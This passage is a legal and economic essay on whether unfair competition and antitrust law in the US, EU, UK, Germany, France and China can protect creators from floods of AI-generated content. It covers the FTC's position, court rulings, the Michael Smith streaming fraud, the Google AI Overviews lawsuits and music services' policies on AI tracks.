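In an October 2023 comment to the U.S. Copyright Office, the FTC argued that training a generative AI tool on protected works without consent, or selling its output, may breach section 5 as well as copyright law. It said the risk was greatest where the infringer misled the public, traded on a creator's good name or did something that "diminishes the value of her existing or future works". It added that conduct consistent with copyright law may still breach section 5. In a summary of the comment, the FTC gave the example of a consumer who thinks a particular musician made a work that AI produced.

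The phrase about diminished value comes closest to describing content flooding, but in context it describes what makes a copyright violation worse. The FTC did not explain what would make conduct unfair if it violated no copyright.

The law professors Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag (2023) objected to that phrase in a reply to the Copyright Office. They argued that all competition lowers what producers earn, whether they make novels or cars, so a fall in the value of someone's work cannot show that a rival acted unfairly. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Brunswick*, although the FTC does not have to prove antitrust injury. Samuelson and colleagues also complained that the FTC had relied on a roundtable at which 11 of the 12 witnesses were creators or spoke for them. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *The FTC is Meddling in AI Creativity* (2024) that the FTC has no jurisdiction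 over copyright.

Stout and colleagues accept that section 5 can cover copyright infringement, but argue that it does not cover copying that copyright law permits as fair use. Otherwise, one federal law would prohibit AI developers from doing what another allows. They compare this to negligence law, where breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself, but only if the person had no legal excuse. The analogy partly works against them, because someone who obeys a statute can still be negligent, for example by driving within the speed limit but too fast for fog.

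The evidence from the FTC's own record is stronger. In cases against Dell, Rambus, N-Data and Unocal, the agency alleged that the companies had misled a standards body or a regulator about their patents, or broken licensing promises, after which an industry could not easily switch to other technology. It did not claim that using a valid patent was unfair. A federal appeals court still threw out the order against Rambus, because the FTC had not proved that the standards body would otherwise have chosen differently. If the agency kept to that pattern, it would need to find deception in addition to the training or the uploading.

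### What the present Commission has done

The FTC has become less willing to act against AI tools since 2023. In 2024 it settled a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews from very little input. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the feature's only likely use was to deceive customers, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order*. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, and the FTC has since set aside the order.

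In December 2025 the FTC set the settlement order aside, saying that the alleged facts did not support a violation of section 5 and that the order unduly burdened innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders, according to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

The FTC's next major statement on AI, in July 2026, was on a different subject. It proposed a policy on state laws that require developers to change accurate AI output, and argued that federal rules override such laws when the two conflict. FTC (2026) names Colorado's AI law as an example. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI work had mostly dealt with allegedly deceptive claims about what AI products can do.

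Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* reported in September 2026 that one FTC commissioner, Mark Meador, wants to use the agency's power over unfair methods of competition more ambitiously. That could encourage creators, but the FTC saw no violation in a tool for mass-producing reviews, so it is unlikely to pursue a tool that makes honestly labelled pictures.

### Free-riding, from war news to AI training

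American law on free-riding goes back to the First World War. Britain and France had barred the International News Service (INS), William Randolph Hearst's news agency, from sending war reports home by cable. INS instead copied Associated Press (AP) reports from public bulletin boards and early newspaper editions on the East Coast. It then telegraphed the news to its own customers, and some papers in the west could print it as early as AP's members there.

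In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court held that nobody could own the facts in the news, but that INS, as a direct competitor, could not sell AP's reports while they were still fresh. The majority said INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown", a wrong lawyers call misappropriation. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that knowledge and ideas are generally free for anyone to use once they are published.

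Illustrators who object to AI training make much the same argument as AP, but the doctrine has since narrowed. The ruling rested on a general federal common law that the Supreme Court abolished in 1938, so misappropriation became a matter of state law. The Copyright Act of 1976 then overrode, or "pre-empted", state claims that amount to copyright claims. A state claim survives only if it contains an "extra element", such as deception, that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

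A federal appeals court left a small exception for "hot news" claims in *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a dispute over pagers that showed basketball scores during games. It held that such a claim can survive if the plaintiff spends money to gather time-sensitive information, a direct competitor free-rides on that work, and the free-riding threatens the plaintiff's incentive to continue. The NBA lost because Motorola collected the scores itself. An illustrator could show expense and direct competition, and perhaps a weaker incentive to draw, but a drawing is not time-sensitive information.

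Courts have applied pre-emption to several AI cases. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors sued over the use of their books to train GPT models. In July 2024 the judge dismissed their unfair competition claim because they had alleged no wrong beyond the copying, but the copyright claim went ahead. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* had also dismissed an unfair competition claim in 2023, holding that copyright law pre-empted part of it and that the authors had "not come close" to alleging any separate fraud or unfairness. The misappropriation doctrine began with news, but in April 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the misappropriation claims of *The New York Times* and other newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft.

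These cases concerned training, but a claim that a generator imitates an illustrator's style would probably fail for the same reason. Copyright law does not protect style, and courts have generally held that it pre-empts state claims even over the parts of a work it does not protect.

### Germany and France

Germany's Act against Unfair Competition lets a competitor sue over an imitation if the imitator avoidably misled buyers about who made the goods, unreasonably exploited or damaged the original's reputation, or dishonestly obtained the knowledge needed to make the imitation. The original must also have features that buyers connect with a particular source. Otherwise imitation is lawful, so German law reaches a result close to American pre-emption without an express statutory rule.

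Most AI pictures would pass this test because they do not imitate one identifiable work. An uploader who put a living illustrator's name in the title of a generated picture would be easier to sue, since using the name exploits the illustrator's reputation.

French courts go further under the doctrine of parasitism, which judges developed from the Civil Code's general rule on liability for fault. A business may not place itself in another's wake to profit from its efforts, know-how, reputation or investment, even if customers are not confused and the two businesses do not compete. In June 2024 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, upheld a judgment for the sports retailer Decathlon against sellers of a snorkelling mask that resembled its Easybreath model. Decathlon had invested in developing and advertising the product.

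A claimant alleging parasitism must identify a particular thing of economic value and show that the defendant meant to profit from it, and ideas remain free for everyone to use. Intent is easier to show against a tool provider than against an uploader, because a developer decides to train on other people's work, while most uploaders do not know whose work lies behind a picture. But a single illustrator would struggle to show what a developer gained from their drawings when it trained the model on billions of images. Organisations of publishers and authors can present a larger body of work, and three of them sued Meta in Paris in March 2025 over its use of books for training, alleging both parasitism and copyright infringement.

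### China

China amended its Anti-Unfair Competition Law in June 2025, effective 15 October. The amended law bans businesses from organising fake reviews to help others advertise, and from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by bypassing technical protection. It also bans platforms from forcing their sellers to price below cost, but it does not limit how many works a business may publish.

The most relevant AI ruling came before those changes took effect. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) reported it in August 2025, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised it in 2026. Two companies ran an AI writing tool that could, with one click, produce a product recommendation or travel guide of several hundred words in the style of a well-known social media platform. They encouraged users to publish the posts there, although the platform's rules required people to share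 real experiences. The platform's operator sued.

According to *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026), the court rejected the companies' argument that their tool was neutral technology, because what mattered was where they used it, whom it targeted and how. It held that the law protects the platform's collection of authentic recommendations, built up at considerable cost, as a competitive interest. It also found that the companies had failed to take reasonable care, and ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan, about $14,700.

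Cheap mass production was one part of the case, since subscriptions to the tool cost only 40 to 168 yuan, but the posts also described experiences that nobody had had. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) quotes the analyst Liu Dingding, who sees that falsity and the diversion of traffic as the core of the case. The FTC found no violation by Rytr, whose tool did much the same thing.

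The platform won, not the people whose genuine reviews competed with the fakes. A stock library could try a similar claim against a tool provider that encouraged users to upload AI-generated images, if the library had promised its customers that people made every picture. Adobe Stock could not, because it accepts AI-generated images.

The same court has also refused to let unfair competition law duplicate copyright. In December 2024, it ruled on an AI platform that let users generate images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. It found copyright infringement but rejected the unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law only supplements copyright law and the platform had not set out to disrupt the market (summarised by Hogan Lovells).

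### Borrowed names and voices

Creators have a better chance of winning when someone uses their name or voice. The Lanham Act, the US federal trademark law, bans false endorsement, meaning conduct likely to mislead people into thinking that someone sponsors or approves a product. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld most of a $2.5 million award to the singer Tom Waits after Frito-Lay imitated his voice in a radio advertisement.

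The Lanham Act is harder to apply to AI voices if nobody uses the artist's name. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the company Lovo for selling AI clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their Lanham Act claims but let the case continue under the state's privacy and consumer protection laws. A Tennessee law in force since July 2024 protects a person's voice directly, and also covers tools whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission.

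German courts protect voices as part of a person's general personality right. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay a notional licence fee of €4,000 for using an AI voice that sounded like Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German.

Authors face impersonation too. In 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that she believed were AI-generated. Amazon eventually removed them. An impersonation claim does not depend on how the books were made, because a human impostor would have broken the same rules.

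### When nobody mentions AI

Undisclosed AI authorship is less clearly deceptive. Authors have long used pen names, and silence is not normally a false statement. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Lanham Act's ban on misstating the "origin" of goods concerns who produced the physical goods, not who wrote the content. A publisher therefore does not break that rule by failing to credit the real author or an AI tool.

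An uploader who advertises a generated picture as hand-drawn makes a false statement, and a competitor may sue for false advertising if the claim influences buyers and costs the competitor sales. It is uncertain whether such claims influence buyers. iStock promotes its library as free of AI, so it presumably expects some customers to care, but buyers on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied readily chose images labelled as AI. The competitor would also have to show that the false label, rather than the picture's subject or its place in the search results, lost them the sale.

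Under European consumer law, a business can mislead people by leaving out information they need to decide whether to buy. A reader who chooses a memoir because of the author's life has a good argument that AI authorship is such information, but the argument is weaker for a picture of a sunset on a company's website. Amazon's disclosure rule does not solve this problem, because buyers never see what uploaders declare.

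### The prosecution of Michael Smith

The clearest case involving AI and deception is criminal. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used bots to play songs and collected the royalties. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) describes how the scheme worked.

Smith bought thousands of email accounts, opened streaming accounts with them in false names, and paid for family plans because they cost less per user. In October 2017 he worked out his income in an email to himself. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day. That made 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent each, he would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Later he had as many as 10,000 active bot accounts.

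Smith did not have enough songs to keep the number of plays per song low, so he wrote to his partners that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". From 2018 he got the songs from the head of an AI music company, under a contract for 1,000 to 10,000 a month. The company received the greater of $2,000 a month or 15 percent of the songs' streaming revenue. Smith gave the tracks random titles and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Knuckles" and "Calorie Event". He acquired hundreds of thousands of AI songs, which the bots played billions of times. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play.

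When companies asked about the plays, he denied any fraud. In September 2024 prosecutors charged him with three offences, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, and alleged that he had taken more than $10 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud* reports that in March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Curcio (2026), in *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*. Prosecutors wanted a sentence of nearly four years. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

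Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme had hardly affected any artist. That is probably true of any one artist, since $8 million over seven years is tiny beside the $11 billion that Spotify alone paid out in 2025. But royalties come from a shared pool, so the others paid from it together lost about as much as Smith gained. Wire fraud depends on lying to obtain money, regardless of how many people share the loss.

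AI made Smith's fraud larger, but the scheme was illegal because he used bots to play the songs. He had started with human-made music from a publicist's catalogue and needed AI songs only to hide the bots. If real subscribers had chosen to play the same songs as often, other musicians would have lost the same royalties, but prosecutors would have had no fraud case.

### Has volume alone ever been enough?

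German courts once came close to treating the flooding of a market as unfair competition. In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against a manufacturer that had given households vouchers for free full-size packs of Suwa washing powder, even though nobody had deceived customers or copied a rival's product. The court objected that the giveaway went beyond letting people try the powder and could clog the market, since households with a free supply would stop buying from anyone else.

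That reasoning would help a photographer competing with a mass of nearly free pictures, but the court later became much more tolerant. In 2003 it allowed publishers to hand out free newspapers funded by advertising, although publishers of paid newspapers feared losing readers. In 2018 it rejected the publisher Axel Springer's claim against the company behind Adblock Plus, software that hides online advertisements. Springer had argued that the software threatened free online journalism, but the court found too little evidence.

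German law still recognises "general market obstruction", which covers conduct that seriously endangers competition in a market as a whole. Creators would struggle to prove such a danger, because sales on the stock-image marketplace grew after AI images arrived and recorded music revenue is still rising. A court order would also achieve less than one against the single manufacturer that issued the Suwa vouchers, because stopping one uploader would remove only a tiny part of the flood.

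Volume matters more in the German rules on unsolicited advertising. Courts there have treated even a single unwanted advertising email as unfair, partly because emails are so cheap that, if they were allowed, every business would send them and recipients would have to sort through them all. AI uploads are similarly cheap and could multiply in the same way. However, the rule protects people from messages sent to them, whereas an AI picture sits in a catalogue until a customer searches for it.

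China's internet regulator has come closest to acting against the volume of AI content itself. In late April 2026 it began a four-month campaign against misuse of AI, whose targets include "digital garbage" and automated accounts that post large amounts of low-quality, repetitive content. The campaign lets officials act against the accounts and the services behind them, but it doesn't give illustrators or musicians a right to claim for lost income.

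## Can antitrust law reach the platforms that distribute or profit from AI content?

A platform is an easier target than thousands of uploaders, because it is a single defendant with records and money, and it controls admission, ranking and pay. A complaint has to identify something the platform does with its market power, because accepting AI works is not an offence. Creators and publishers have accused platforms of making them supply content for AI in return for access to a dominant service, of favouring the platforms' own or cheaper works, and of using their buying power to hold down pay.

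### Content for AI in return for search traffic

Most of the live cases concern Google, which is both a platform and a tool provider. Its AI Overviews are AI-written summaries, based partly on publishers' articles, that appear above the links on a results page. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, cites studies estimating that visits from Google fell by around 25 percent, and by around 50 percent for some publishers or kinds of search. Publishers can block other AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, without losing readers. But Google uses the same crawlers for search and for AI, so a publisher that blocks them disappears from a search engine that handles 89.2 percent of general searches in the United States.

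US antitrust law could describe this as reciprocal dealing or tying. In reciprocal dealing, two firms agree to buy from each other, so a plaintiff must prove an agreement. Tying means refusing to supply one product unless the customer also takes another. A plaintiff must show that the products are separate, that the seller has market power in the first, and that the seller made taking the second a condition of getting the first.

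Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025 and argued both. In January 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had lawfully refused to deal on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*. Penske replied in a brief the next month that Google had broken the exchange of content for traffic that the open web depended on, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*.

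Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske Media's lawsuit against Google over AI search summaries on 30 September 2026, along with a similar one from the education company Chegg. Publishers expected traffic in return for their pages, he wrote, but "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted by Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). The tying claims failed because Google does not promise publishers any particular amount of traffic and the judge regarded search and its AI features as one product. A claim that Google had tried to monopolise another market failed because the plaintiffs defined the market too vaguely, and the judge did not rule on the state-law claims, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* ("US court dismisses Chegg's and Penske Media's claims over AI Overviews").

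### Why suppliers struggle to sue

Mehta had dismissed a similar lawsuit, *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in March 2026. That ruling matters more to photographers and musicians because it explains when a supplier can sue a platform. Two newspaper publishers from Arkansas and Mississippi argued that they supplied Google with content for its search index, and that if Google had faced competition, they could have bargained with other search engines for better terms.

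Mehta applied the *Brunswick* requirement of antitrust injury. A supplier can meet it by showing that buyers formed a cartel to push down the price of what it sells, but normally not by showing that competition has weakened in the market where its customer sells. The publishers described weakened competition among search engines, but they had lost advertising income, customers and licence fees as news publishers. A photographer who complained that a stock library had shut out rivals would face the same objection, unless the complaint was that photographers had fewer buyers for their work.

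Bryant reports that the Penske ruling found antitrust law does not apply to AI Overviews. Singh reads the three dismissals more narrowly, as rejections of the theories the plaintiffs chose. Singh's reading fits better, since the courts based their rulings on what the complaints alleged.

Singh proposes a claim based on Google's power as a buyer. Google acquires publishers' content for two uses, search indexing and AI, and publishers who want to be in the index have to allow the AI use too. In the *Helena* case, Mehta remarked that Google looked like the buyer of the supposedly tied product. Singh's theory avoids this problem because it starts from Google being the buyer. It also places the harm in the market where publishers sell.

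Google would probably answer that search and AI answers are now one service, so there is only one use. Mehta has already accepted something close to that. Publishers have also never charged search engines for indexing, which makes it harder to estimate a competitive price. Singh wants the government to bring the case, since it would not have to prove antitrust injury.

The government's search case against Google may affect how easily publishers could prove their claims. In 2024 Judge Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and both sides have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. If Google overturned the monopoly finding, publishers would have to prove the monopoly themselves, which is one of the few things they do not have to prove now.

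### Europe's investigations and the UK's order

The lack of an agreement matters less under EU law. Article 102 forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair purchase prices or other unfair trading conditions, and a firm can impose terms on a publisher that never agreed to them. The European Commission would still have to prove dominance and either explain why the terms were unfair or show that they could exclude rivals.

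The Commission opened an investigation into Google in December 2025. One part concerns Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, without appropriate payment or a realistic way to refuse. The other concerns YouTube, where people who upload videos must let Google use them for purposes that include training AI. Google does not pay them for that use, and YouTube's rules prevent other AI developers from using the same videos.

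Creators could fare differently depending on which concern the Commission upholds. If it finds the terms unfair, they could gain payment or a right to refuse. If it finds that Google has given itself privileged access, it could open YouTube to other AI developers, who would then train on the same videos. That would help competition between AI firms, but film-makers might face more competitors trained on their work.

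In June 2026 Google announced that publishers could opt out of its AI search features. The European Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with replies due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Its investigation was still open in late October, when five French publishers' groups filed a complaint with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines can reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

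A French press trade association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, following a July ruling against Meta (Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The authority fined Google €250 million in 2024, partly because Google had used press articles to train its chatbot without telling the publishers. Unlike photographers and novelists, French publishers have a special right under EU law to negotiate payment for online use of their articles.

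The UK has gone furthest in changing Google's conduct. Under a law passed in 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a firm "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The CMA can then set rules for that firm without first proving an abuse. It gave Google this status in search in October 2025. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and requiring Google to rank search results fairly. In June it ordered Google to let publishers restrict the use of their content, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

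An opt-out gives a publisher control over its own articles but not much bargaining power. If ten newspapers report the same election result and one opts out, Google can write its summary from the other nine. The newspaper that opted out still loses readers to the summary and may also lose its link there. Opting out would hurt Google more if most publishers did it together, or if a publisher had a story that nobody else had.

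### Favouring the platform's own AI output

A platform that sells its own AI works could also place them above everyone else's. In the United States, the plaintiff would have to show that the platform has monopoly power in the market for those works, or is dangerously close to gaining it. The newspapers in *Helena* could not show this. They put Google's share of online news at 66 percent by counting every visit to Google and YouTube as a visit for news, including visits to watch old music videos. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The newspapers had also admitted that the online news market was relatively easy to enter and already had at least 215 major outlets.

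The markets for self-published books, stock images and background music are even easier to enter, and generative AI has lowered the barriers further. The flood of AI works that hurts human creators therefore makes it harder for them to prove that any one seller of those works has monopoly power.

In the EU, a platform can break the law by using its power in one market to favour itself in another. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for placing its own shopping service above rival ones. The Commission must still show that the conduct went beyond normal competition and could shut out rivals, because the court did not ban all self-favouring.

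The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, goes further by banning designated firms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. The European Commission need not show harm to competition. *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026), adopted in July, found that Google had broken this rule by favouring its own services, such as shopping comparison and flight, train and lodging services.

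For publishers to benefit from the Digital Markets Act, the Commission would have to treat AI Overviews as a separate service that competes with news sites. Google would say they are part of how its search engine now answers questions. The Act also applies only to the few firms the Commission has designated, so it would not reach most image libraries and music services. If Adobe ranked pictures from its own generator above photographers' work, a photographer would have to rely on Article 102 and prove that Adobe was dominant.

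### Cheap tracks on music playlists

Music services have faced a related accusation for years. In late 2024 the journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* that Spotify ran an internal programme called "Perfect Fit Content". Under the programme, she wrote, Spotify bought background music from production companies on cheaper terms and tracked how much of it appeared on playlists for relaxing or concentrating. By 2023 more than 150 of these playlists consisted almost entirely of such music. Spotify denied encouraging staff to add the tracks.

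The reporting covered music that people had made, often for a flat fee and under invented artist names. It showed that Spotify had a commercial reason to prefer some tracks and that those tracks dominated certain playlists. It did not show that Spotify filled the playlists with AI music or broke competition law.

A service pays out the same royalty pool whether people play human songs or AI songs at the usual rate, so it saves on royalties only when owners accept a lower rate. Suppose the pool is €100 for 10,000 plays, and 1,000 of those plays move to tracks whose owners accept 30 percent less. The discounted tracks then receive €7 and the other tracks €90. If the service keeps the remaining €3, other musicians lose €10.

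Spotify openly accepts a discount of this size through Discovery Mode, which lets artists and labels give up 30 percent of the royalties on certain plays in return for more recommendations. In November 2025 a subscriber brought a proposed class action in New York, alleging that the service had deceived listeners by presenting paid promotion as personal recommendations. A musician who wanted to bring a competition claim would instead have to show that Spotify was dominant in a relevant market and that the scheme excluded other suppliers or imposed unfair terms. The Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share. Spotify has roughly a third of the world's streaming subscribers, although its share is higher in some countries.

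If a service began supplying its own AI tracks and paying no royalties on them, it would have a much stronger motive to promote them. Creators would need evidence of how it ranked and paid for those tracks, which only the services now have.

### When a buyer can push down creators' pay

A buyer with enough power to hold prices below the competitive level has monopsony power, the counterpart of a seller's monopoly. US law protects creators against it in some cases. In 2022 a federal judge blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merged company would have bought 49 percent of the US rights to books that publishers expected to be top sellers. Writers of those books would probably have received smaller advances, and the judge did not need to find that readers would pay more. The case concerned books with advances of at least $250,000, so it offers little guidance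 on self-published novelists.

*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) models whether creators would receive enough if AI firms had to pay for training material. In the July version (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026), a single AI firm buys from many creators. The firm announces a price per unit of effort for each creator, and the creators then decide how much effort to put in. Effort makes their work more accurate or useful, which improves the AI model and earns the firm more money.

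A hypothetical example shows how the firm chooses the price it pays creators. Suppose that each unit of effort adds €10 to the firm's revenue, and that h units cost a creator h²/2 euros, so each further unit costs more than the last. A creator offered p euros a unit supplies p units, because any further effort would cost more than p euros a unit.

| Price per unit | Units of effort | Firm's revenue | Firm pays | Firm's profit | Creator's gain after costs |
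|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 | 3 | €30 | €9 | €21 | €4.50 |
| €5 | 5 | €50 | €25 | €25 | €12.50 |
| €7 | 7 | €70 | €49 | €21 | €24.50 |
| €10 | 10 | €100 | €100 | €0 | €50 |

The firm earns most at €5. Raising the price to €6 would bring in one more unit, worth €10, but would cost €11: €6 for the new unit and €1 more for each of the five the firm was already buying. Ten units would be best for society, because every unit up to the tenth is worth more than it costs to make, but at €5 the creator makes only five.

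In the January draft, Farboodi and colleagues blamed low prices mainly on similarity between creators' works, because someone who sells one work effectively sells part of the others. They corrected this in the July version, attributing the low prices to the firm's buying power, with similarity determining which creators bear the shortfall.

The most original creators fall furthest short of the effort that would be best for society. In the example, a creator whose work does not follow common trends produces €10 of value per unit of effort, whatever other people make, and puts in half the ideal effort. In a very large market of creators who all follow the same trend, each puts in about 79 percent of the ideal. Extra work of the same kind adds less and less value there, so the ideal amount is already small, and a modest reduction is enough to make the remaining effort worthwhile. Dai and colleagues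 call the difference an "originality penalty". The term describes effort relative to the ideal and does not mean that original creators earn less than imitators.

The proposed remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for all creators at once. The firm would pay it a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on effort, and the intermediary would divide the money according to what each creator contributed. The model assumes that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator made and how useful their work was, but no collecting society has that information. Creators who negotiate prices together may also break the rules against cartels.

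The model supports publishers' complaints about Google better than complaints about flooding, because it concerns material that an AI firm buys for training, not pictures or songs that compete for customers. It also assumes that creators have only one buyer. If an illustrator can sell to several AI firms, or still earns a living from ordinary commissions, one firm's low offer does less damage. Finally, the model predicts that creators who receive nothing for training will make no effort, whereas real authors also write for readers.

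A court would not accept the model as proof of a violation. In the United States, a firm that gained buying power lawfully may normally use it to pay less, just as a lawful monopolist may charge a high price. A plaintiff must also show, for example, a cartel of buyers, a merger or conduct that drives out other buyers. EU law can prohibit an unfair purchase price directly, but the Commission would have to show what a fair one was. It is also unclear whether music services use buying power to underpay musicians. In 2022 the CMA studied music streaming and concluded that neither the services nor the record companies were likely to be making large excess profits that they could share with creators.

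### The Getty–Shutterstock merger

The question of AI competition became a practical one when Getty Images and Shutterstock agreed to merge in January 2025. The US Department of Justice ended its review later that year without imposing conditions, but the UK's CMA sent the deal for an in-depth investigation in November 2025 after finding that it might weaken competition in editorial and stock pictures.

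Merger authorities examine whether customers would have enough alternatives after a deal. A merged image library has less power to raise prices when customers can easily generate a picture instead of licensing one. Goldberg and Lam's evidence that buyers accept AI images supports this argument for ordinary stock pictures. The argument is much weaker for editorial pictures, because a newspaper cannot use a generated picture of yesterday's football match.

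An image generator gives customers an alternative to a photo library, but it does not license new photographs and pay photographers a royalty for each use. A merger of two large libraries could therefore leave customers with enough alternatives while photographers have one fewer large library to sell through. To block the merger because of its effect on photographers, an authority would have to examine the market in which libraries obtain pictures, as the judge did with publishers and authors.

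### What a successful case could change

A successful claim about terms of access could let publishers refuse AI use without leaving the search results, or oblige Google to negotiate. One about ranking could stop a platform from putting its own AI works first, and one about buying power could raise pay or keep a second buyer in the market. Each would change how one company treats creators, but independent uploaders could still publish as many AI works as before.

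Some remedies might help those uploaders. A library that rejected pictures from other companies' generators while promoting its own would invite a complaint of self-favouring, and the simplest way to resolve it might be to accept pictures from every generator. Higher royalties have a similar effect. If a competition authority made a music service put 75 percent of its revenue into the royalty pool instead of 70, human musicians would earn about 7 percent more for the same plays, but so would anyone with AI songs on the service, which would give them a reason to upload more.

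## May platforms and creators limit AI content together?

Platforms can also refuse AI works without a court order. By December 2026, most large music services had each set their own rules on AI songs. One company can usually adopt such a rule without breaking competition law, but if several rivals agree on the same rule, they may be running an illegal boycott.

### What each service does alone

Deezer refuses to pay for fraudulent plays, labels albums that contain AI songs, and keeps AI songs out of its recommendations. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), before the end of the year listeners will get a switch that removes AI tracks, albums and the artists behind them from search results. The switch will help only those who turn it on. In the November survey that Wendel reports, 41 percent of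 streaming users wanted such a filter.

Deezer does not usually label songs made partly with AI. But its AI label covers a whole album even if only one track is AI-generated, so a musician who adds one generated interlude to a recorded album gets the same label as someone who generated all of it. Deezer says labelling whole albums reduces the risk of wrong classifications. It also pays royalties when a real listener plays a fully AI-generated song, and says that removing or demonetising such songs needs "careful consideration".

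Tidal has gone further. In June it began to label fully AI songs and stopped paying royalties on them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. In November it announced that from 9 December it will reject and remove every track made entirely with AI, and that distributors, the companies that deliver songs to streaming services, may no longer send it any, according to Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*. Tidal expects to delete 29 million songs by the new year, though Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, puts the number at about 27 million.

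The deletion will probably do little for human musicians' royalties, because Tidal had already stopped paying for the AI songs it detected, and 96 percent of them had never been played. It should help people searching the catalogue more. Songs made with some help from AI may stay. Under Tidal's *AI Policy* before the ban, even a track that was 99 percent AI-generated did not get the label, and Tidal took no action against AI-written compositions. An uploader might still get a generated song past the ban by recording one real instrument over it.

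Spotify's main label describes the artist, not the music. Since September it has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose name and pictures suggest a photorealistic person who does not exist. Artists can declare this themselves, but Spotify's staff also review profiles, starting with those with larger audiences, and artists can appeal. Spotify recommends these artists only to listeners who follow them. A real person who generates every song with AI gets no badge, and neither does an invented artist with an obviously drawn face. How the music was made appears only in "AI Credits", which artists fill in voluntarily.

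YouTube also relies largely on uploaders to disclose AI content. The disclosure rule it introduced in March 2024 covered realistic content made or altered with AI, but not obvious animation or AI help with scripts. YouTube can add the label itself if an uploader does not. Unlike the label, which only informs viewers, its decision in December to stop paying subscription royalties on fully AI songs directly affects income.

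### Why one service may usually decide for itself

US law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* in 1919. So Tidal can refuse AI songs, and uploaders it turns away can still publish on Spotify or YouTube.

The freedom is narrower for a company with monopoly power. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the only daily newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper was trying to monopolize the market. Tidal's rule for distributors concerns only what they deliver to Tidal. If a dominant service threatened to drop any distributor that also supplied AI songs to a smaller rival, its conduct would be much closer to the newspaper's.

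In the EU, a dominant service would also have to avoid unfair terms and unjustified discrimination under Article 102. A rule against fraud or impersonation would be easier to defend if the service published its definition of AI music, let artists appeal wrong labels and applied the rule to its own AI tracks.

### When rivals agree to exclude AI work

Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty cover agreements between companies, even if none of them is dominant. An old case about dresses comes closest to the problem of AI content.

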